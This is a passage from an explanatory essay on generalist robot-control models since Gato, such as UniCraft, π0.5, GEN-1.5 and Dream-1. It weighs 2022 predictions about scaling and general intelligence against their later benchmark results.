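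Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every dedicated robot model. Playground notes that robots are still slow, and Black Forest Labs likewise considers latency and size the practical limits of such general models. They suit tasks where nothing moves while the model computes, such as painting on a canvas, but not catching a falling pen. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with impressive results after five iterations.

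### Whether a slow and a fast network make one model

Figure describes Helix as a single set of weights. This is reasonable because the company trained both networks together, using errors in the small network's actions to adjust the weights of both, and uses the same weights for every task. The claim is weaker for Helix 02, because Figure trained its balance controller as a separate network, entirely in simulation.

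Helix, however, is not a single sequence model like Gato. Gato puts image patches, words and motor commands into one sequence and predicts text and actions with the same output layer. Helix's networks communicate only through a vector, and the small one has its own image encoder and outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens. Engineers also decided where to divide the system and how often each part runs, which is the kind of hand-designed structure Gato was meant to avoid.

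On the real robot, Gato was hardly a sequence model. Its input included no history, prompt or earlier actions, and it chose the five numbers of each action independently. It turned one observation into one action, using the same weights that played Atari and wrote captions. Gato's best evidence from real robots therefore supports sharing weights across tasks, but not treating control as the prediction of a long sequence.

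Gato's design still has one advantage over Helix's, because its whole network takes part in every action. In Helix, the robot can't respond to something only the large model can recognise until that model's next update, roughly an eighth of a second later. In the meantime, its reactions depend on the small network's 80 million parameters.

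## Predictions of 2022 and the systems in use since

Within days of Gato's release, readers were arguing about where its approach would lead. Some concluded that human-level AI now needed only larger models, while others saw nothing new. The systems built since then make it possible to check many of these predictions.

### What people predicted in May 2022

Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who worked on Gato, made the boldest statement when he wrote on Twitter on 14 May 2022, two days after the announcement, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the full thread, reprinted in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, he used "scale" to mean making models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster at sampling, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and output, and innovative data. He expected progress on these problems to deliver artificial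 general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable and versatile as a person. He saw no need for "philosophy about symbols", and believed that large networks could already create and use symbols, meaning explicit elements such as words, rules and the variables in a program.

He was answering an opinion piece that compared Gato to a games console with 600 games stored on it. Its writer argued that Gato was a bundle of narrow models, whereas a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. He feared that AGI was decades, perhaps centuries, away.

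The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also replied, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He used "alt intelligence" to mean the practice of substituting huge amounts of data for human-like intelligence. He granted that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough, but they disagreed about what else was needed, since almost nothing on de Freitas's list came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy.

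Marcus's main evidence was unreliability. Gato could be brilliant one moment and make an absurd mistake the next, and the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He thought that, despite billions of dollars of investment, neural networks still made much the same errors that critics had described in 1988. He also thought Sutton's argument in the "bitter lesson" gave too little credit to hand-engineered knowledge, on which nearly all the world's software still depends. He argued that success on some problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest.

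On LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, one commenter on *A Generalist Agent* called Gato a "sub-human-level AGI". Some readers began to expect AGI sooner. Another commenter objected that Gato only mimicked its demonstrators and could not try out actions in a mental simulation to improve itself. This commenter expected larger versions to improve steadily, but thought methods that could plan and experiment would eventually improve faster.

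Several machine-learning practitioners had a different objection. They saw Gato as distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. They thought it was no more of a generalist than a folder of specialist models with a script that loads the right one, and argued that anyone with a new task could fine-tune the most similar specialist instead of using Gato. Defenders replied that there may be no suitable specialist, since the demonstrations may come from a person, for example, or from a program that relies on information a real robot does not have.

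One sceptic also expected that separate networks using each other as tools would handle the hardest tasks of any given time more efficiently than a single network. As data and computing power grew, single networks would take over the older tasks, and people would use combinations of networks for new and harder ones.

These views imply claims that later systems can test:

| Claim | Source | Evidence that would support it |
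|---|---|---|
| Scale, with better memory, speed and data, is enough | de Freitas | scaled-up systems overcome Gato's main failures |
| Large networks can create and use symbols themselves | de Freitas | networks write and correct working programs |
| Scaling alone will not cure unreliability | Marcus | much larger models still fail erratically at simple tasks |
| Hand-engineered knowledge remains essential | Marcus | the best systems still contain a lot of it |
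| Pure imitation will fall behind planning and experiment | LessWrong commenter | practice adds skills that copying does not |
| A generalist adds nothing to its specialists | forum practitioners | no transfer between tasks, even in larger models |
| The hardest tasks need several networks | forum sceptic | leading systems divide such work among networks |

### One set of weights for everything on a screen

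General models now commonly handle the kinds of tasks Gato performed that need only a screen. GPT-6 Astra, for example, converses, interprets pictures, plays games and operates computers with one set of weights. These models take a written instruction in place of Gato's demonstration prompt. They were developed from language models trained on text and images, not from Gato's collection of game and robot recordings.

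The comparison with a games console fits later systems poorly, because they use their abilities together. To fill in a form on a website, a model has to read the request, find the right box in a screenshot and decide where to click. Separate specialist models could do this only if something passed information between them.

Models are still weak at games that keep running while the model computes its next action, and SIMA 2 needed further training to play with a keyboard and mouse.

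### How a language model drives a robot

Language models can control robots in a similar way. In *Alignment Drives Reuse*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026) describe UniCraft, a system in which a general model controls simulated robots by writing Python programs. They tried it with GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The model does not output motor commands. Its programs call skills, which are ordinary procedures with names such as "pick" and "move to", and an adapter for each robot turns the calls into movement. Picking up a cup works like this:

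1. Image-processing software finds the cup in the camera picture and measures its position in metres.
2. The model writes a program that calls the "pick" skill with the cup as its target.
3. The skill works out how to grasp the cup from its shape and the limits of the gripper.
4. The adapter converts the grasp into the robot's own coordinates, calculates the joint movements and sends them to the robot's controller.
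5. The adapter returns the position the gripper actually reached. If this is too far from the target, the movement counts as a failure.
6. The model reads the result, asks for a new picture if it needs one, and writes the next program.

Step 1 relies on classical geometry. If a point appears at pixel $(u, v)$ and its measured distance along the camera's viewing direction is $d$, its position in the room is

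$$p = R\,\big(d\,K^{-1}[u, v, 1]^{\top}\big) + t,$$

where $K$ describes the lens and $R$ and $t$ give the camera's orientation and position. Suppose the lens has a focal length of 500 pixels. A point 100 pixels to the right of the image centre and half a metre away then lies 0.5 × 100/500 = 0.1 metres to the right. Gato had to learn such relationships from recordings, while UniCraft has them built in.

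#### Learning by revising code

UniCraft learns without demonstrations or changes to the model's weights. Each model began with no skills and practised 180 tasks on six kinds of robot, for a total of 2,700 attempts. After every 150 attempts, a language model analysed the results and proposed changes to the skills or to the written guidance on using them.

UniCraft then tested each proposal on a selection of tasks. It kept a change only if success fell on none of them and rose on at least one, or if success stayed the same and the robot needed fewer steps. With GPT-6 Astra, 12 of 31 proposals passed. The test covers only some of the tasks, so a change can still lower success on the others. Gemini's success on one group of unfamiliar kitchen tasks fell from 23.75% to 17.5% after the second round of practice and recovered only to 21.25% after the third.

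#### Success rates in simulation

The tests used practised tasks with new starting conditions, as well as new tasks. LIBERO-PRO uses a fixed arm, RoboTwin 2.0 uses pairs of arms, and RoboCasa365 uses an arm on wheels in a kitchen.

| System | LIBERO-PRO | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra giving gripper movements directly | 9% | 10% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra writing programs, two earlier systems | 18% and 30% | – | 3.75% (one system) |
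| GPT-6 Astra with skills or software refined by practice, two other systems | 62% and 62% | 64% (one system) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra with UniCraft | 86% | 89.25% | 37.5% |
| π0.5, with separate weights for each benchmark | 59% | 46% | 10.63% |

The same general model's success rate thus ranged from one in ten to nearly nine in ten, depending on how it controlled the robot. With the other two models, direct control succeeded in only 1% to 6% of attempts. Even in "direct" control, the model only proposes how the gripper should move, and a conventional controller drives the motors.

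The comparison does not isolate the effect of calling skills, because UniCraft also had practice and the systems used different software to recognise objects. The two systems that wrote programs without UniCraft's long practice did better than direct control but far worse than UniCraft, so the programs and the practice probably both matter.

Better general models also make better robot controllers, even when the code beneath them stays the same. Wang and colleagues froze the skills developed with GPT-6 Astra, gave them to five other models, and tested them on robots that had not been used to develop the skills. The success rate ranged from 24.7% with MiniMax M3.1 Flash to 67.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, about the same as Astra's 66.7%.

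#### New robots and remaining failures

The robots in that test were Sawyer, the kind of arm Gato controlled, and the two-armed Baxter and Tiago. Astra's success rose to 83.3% when the robots were given twice as many steps. On a fourth new robot, a pair of ARX-X5 arms, Astra completed 74.0% of RoboTwin tasks, compared with 88.5% on the robots used for practice. The ARX-X5 closely resembles one of the practice robots.

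The skills carried over because developers wrote an adapter for each new robot, with its coordinates and gripper limits. Gato's developers hoped for a different kind of transfer, in which the network itself would have to learn how the new body moves. Writing an adapter may still be much less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations.

Long tasks remained difficult. On practised kitchen tasks with several stages, Astra succeeded only 15% of the time, and it repeatedly failed to rinse a sink or steam food in a microwave. Its later actions sometimes undid earlier ones, and it was unreliable at delicate contact. In another test on 42 tasks, Astra completed 54.8% of attempts overall, including four of five at plugging in a charger but none at making toast.

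All of these tests were in simulation. The time limits counted only the robot's steps, so there was no limit on how long the model took to respond. Successful attempts with the three strongest models typically needed 24 to 33 requests to the model, which could be slow on a real robot. Fan and colleagues also found that a small specialised policy can beat Astra with unfamiliar simulated arms.

### From RT-2 to π0.5

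Another way to use a general model is to train it to output a robot's actions directly. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, which outputs motor commands as tokens, as Gato does. RT-2 established the vision-language-action model as a standard design.

π0.5, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025, also builds on a pretrained model. The company designed it to work in homes that were not in its training data. It can first write the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generate the movement by flow matching. One network therefore both plans in language and controls the arms, which is closer to Gato's idea than a language model that calls separate skills.

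In practice, developers often turn such a model into specialists. Wang and colleagues tested π0.5 with a different set of weights on each benchmark, because each set had been adapted to that benchmark. A model's results can vary widely between benchmarks. X-VLA scored 96% on LIBERO-PRO, ten points more than UniCraft, but its RoboTwin version scored only 10%.

### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5: showing a robot what to do

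Generalist AI, the company behind GEN-0, moved away from pretrained language models. Two of its founders, Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, had worked on RT-2 at Google DeepMind. But according to Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, the company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, mostly on recordings of people working with hand-held grippers. It considers pretrained language and image models a substitute for physical data, useful only while such data is scarce.

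GEN-1 followed in April 2026. According to company figures reported by Robotics & Automation News (2026), it had a 99% success rate on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model, and worked at up to three times the speed. It needed about an hour of robot data to adapt to a new task. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company as calling these "production-level success rates". The figures are for simple tasks to which the model had already been adapted, so they are evidence of reliability on practised work, not of general ability.

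#### A demonstration in the context window

Gato could not learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt. Generalist tested whether the next model, GEN-1.5 from August 2026, could. The model has a window of 30 seconds and produces 100 actions a second. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports the results of putting a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into that window.

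| Adaptation | Data for each task | Average success on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration as a prompt, no change to the weights | one demonstration | 59% |
| Ten steps of training | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% |

The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a zip or a jar and taking money out of a wallet. The demonstrator usually used hand-held grippers. In some cases the robot could also copy a demonstration done with bare hands or in a simulator, although the model had not trained on any simulated data. When the team put demonstrations of two tasks into the window together, GEN-1.5 performed the tasks one after the other and added the movements needed to get from the first to the second.

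The 59% figure is more relevant to Gato's hypothesis because it comes from one fixed set of weights. The ten training steps produce different weights for each task, but change them by less than 0.15%, so most of what the robot needs must already be in the model.

It is still unclear how much the model learns from the demonstration. Generalist itself compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. A few seconds of video can hardly teach a robot to grasp, but they can indicate which of its existing skills to use. Gato's prompts had the same purpose, and the forum critics meant roughly this kind of selection when they described a script that loads the right specialist.

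GEN-1.5 seems to do more than that, because it can join separate demonstrations and recover from mistakes. After brief training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it also used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. The team searched the model's training data for similar scenes and found no close match.

But the company did not choose its ten tasks to be very different from the training data, which includes activities in homes, warehouses and factories. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, is cautiously optimistic but points out that the result depends on how different they are. If the model has opened many similar jars, opening a new one is not much of a new task. Running the model without a demonstration, or with a demonstration of the wrong task, would help measure what the prompt contributes, since the model may infer the task just from seeing a closed jar.

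All the main figures for GEN-1.5 come from the company, as Wallstreetcn notes. The company has not published the model's parameter count or enough detail for others to reproduce it. Outside researchers cannot yet determine how new the ten tasks were.

### Dream-1 and unfamiliar robots

Dream-1 tests whether a model can control new robot bodies, whereas GEN-1.5 mainly tests new tasks. The start-up Dream Labs released Dream-1 in October 2026 as an online service for robot owners, starting at $3 an hour. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) calls it a "World Action Model", which predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Its developers say it can control a two-armed robot with simple grippers without any recordings from that robot.

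The idea came from an earlier model, DreamZero. After training on 30 minutes of data from a new robot, DreamZero performed tasks that were not in that data. Dream-1 is meant to need no data from a new robot.

The company shows Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and several real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier. Testers at 12 sites, among them Hugging Face and the Korean university KAIST, ran it on their own machines. The tasks include folding a shirt, hanging up a mug and putting an egg into a carton.

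Dream Labs selected the simulated examples, showing up to five "picked rollouts" for each robot. These clips can show that Dream-1 sometimes works on a robot it has never controlled, but not how often. RoboCat, by comparison, needed fine-tuning before it could work with its new KUKA arm. Dream Labs itself speaks of "early signs". All these robots have two arms with similar grippers, a much narrower range of bodies than Gato's, which included walkers and game controllers.

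Because the service is public, outsiders can measure what the clips don't show. For a useful test, they would choose the robots and tasks in advance and count every attempt.

### How the predictions have fared

De Freitas was right about much of what would improve. Longer memory let users prompt a robot with a demonstration, and faster sampling allowed larger models to control robots in real time. More data and parameters improved conversation from Gato's clumsy replies to chatbots that people use every day. Several of these gains required new methods, such as flow matching and action chunks, but that is consistent with his prediction because he had called for research on speed and memory.

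His larger claim, that solving these problems will deliver AGI, remains undecided. People still disagree about what AGI means and whether scaling can achieve it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the alternative that AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues favour. Their system would predict a compressed, abstract description of the world instead of every word or pixel, and learn from the consequences of its actions. A robot using one such model, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before.

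In 2022, Marcus wrote that no AI system came close to understanding an arbitrary text or reasoning about an arbitrary problem. General models now do both across a very wide range of subjects. They got there mainly through larger-scale training, which counts against his view that progress required a fundamental rethink.

His complaint about unreliability still applies to robots. A system that can plug in a charger but not make toast has the uneven ability he described. GEN-1's 99% suggests that training can remove such errors from a particular simple task, but nobody has yet shown comparable reliability across a wide range of unfamiliar physical tasks.

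Both men can claim support from UniCraft on symbols and hand-engineered knowledge. GPT-6 Astra writes and corrects programs full of variables, conditions and loops, so a large network can create and use symbols, as de Freitas said. But UniCraft also depends on geometry, coordinate conventions and robot adapters that people designed, and Astra did very badly when it had to specify movements directly. GEN-1.5 relies much less on such engineering, so it is unclear whether robots will still need it once there is enough physical data.

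The LessWrong commenter who expected pure imitation to fall behind was mostly right. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the policies that the Generalist Embodied Agent had learned by imitation. It also helped SIMA 2, and UniCraft learned from practice without demonstrations. But imitation has not reached its limit, since GEN-1.5 learned mainly by predicting recorded actions and its error was still falling after eight months of training.

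Critics who saw Gato as a distillation of specialists described it fairly well, since its transfer results were mixed and most of its skills came from specialists. But their view has failed as a forecast for generalist models. RT-2-X gained skills from another robot's data, and general models combine abilities in ways that no collection of separate specialists could.

Readers who took Gato as a sign of fast progress were right about the speed but less right about how it would happen. Most of the advance came from language models, which were similar to Gato in design but far better at conversation. One of the worried readers also expected that even a much larger Gato could not control a humanoid robot on arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar places, and no system has yet shown that it can do this.

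### Where products use one model or several

The forum sceptic's prediction about separate networks describes the present division quite well. A single general model now handles text, images and computer use, which once needed separate systems. Physical control is harder, and developers still often combine several parts for it.

UniCraft combines a language model with a separate network for finding objects and conventional code for movement. Figure's humanoid uses a large network to interpret the scene and smaller, faster ones to move the body. A LessWrong commenter had suggested in 2022 that running parts of a model at different speeds could solve Gato's timing problem. π0.5, GEN-1.5 and Dream-1 are closer to a single model for robot control, but their makers do not offer them as general assistants or Atari players.

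Even a single robot model often becomes several in use, because customers who need a task done reliably have good reason to fine-tune a copy for it. On GEN-1.5's ten tasks, ten steps of training raised success by 24 percentage points. Starting from the shared model still saves most of the work of training each copy.
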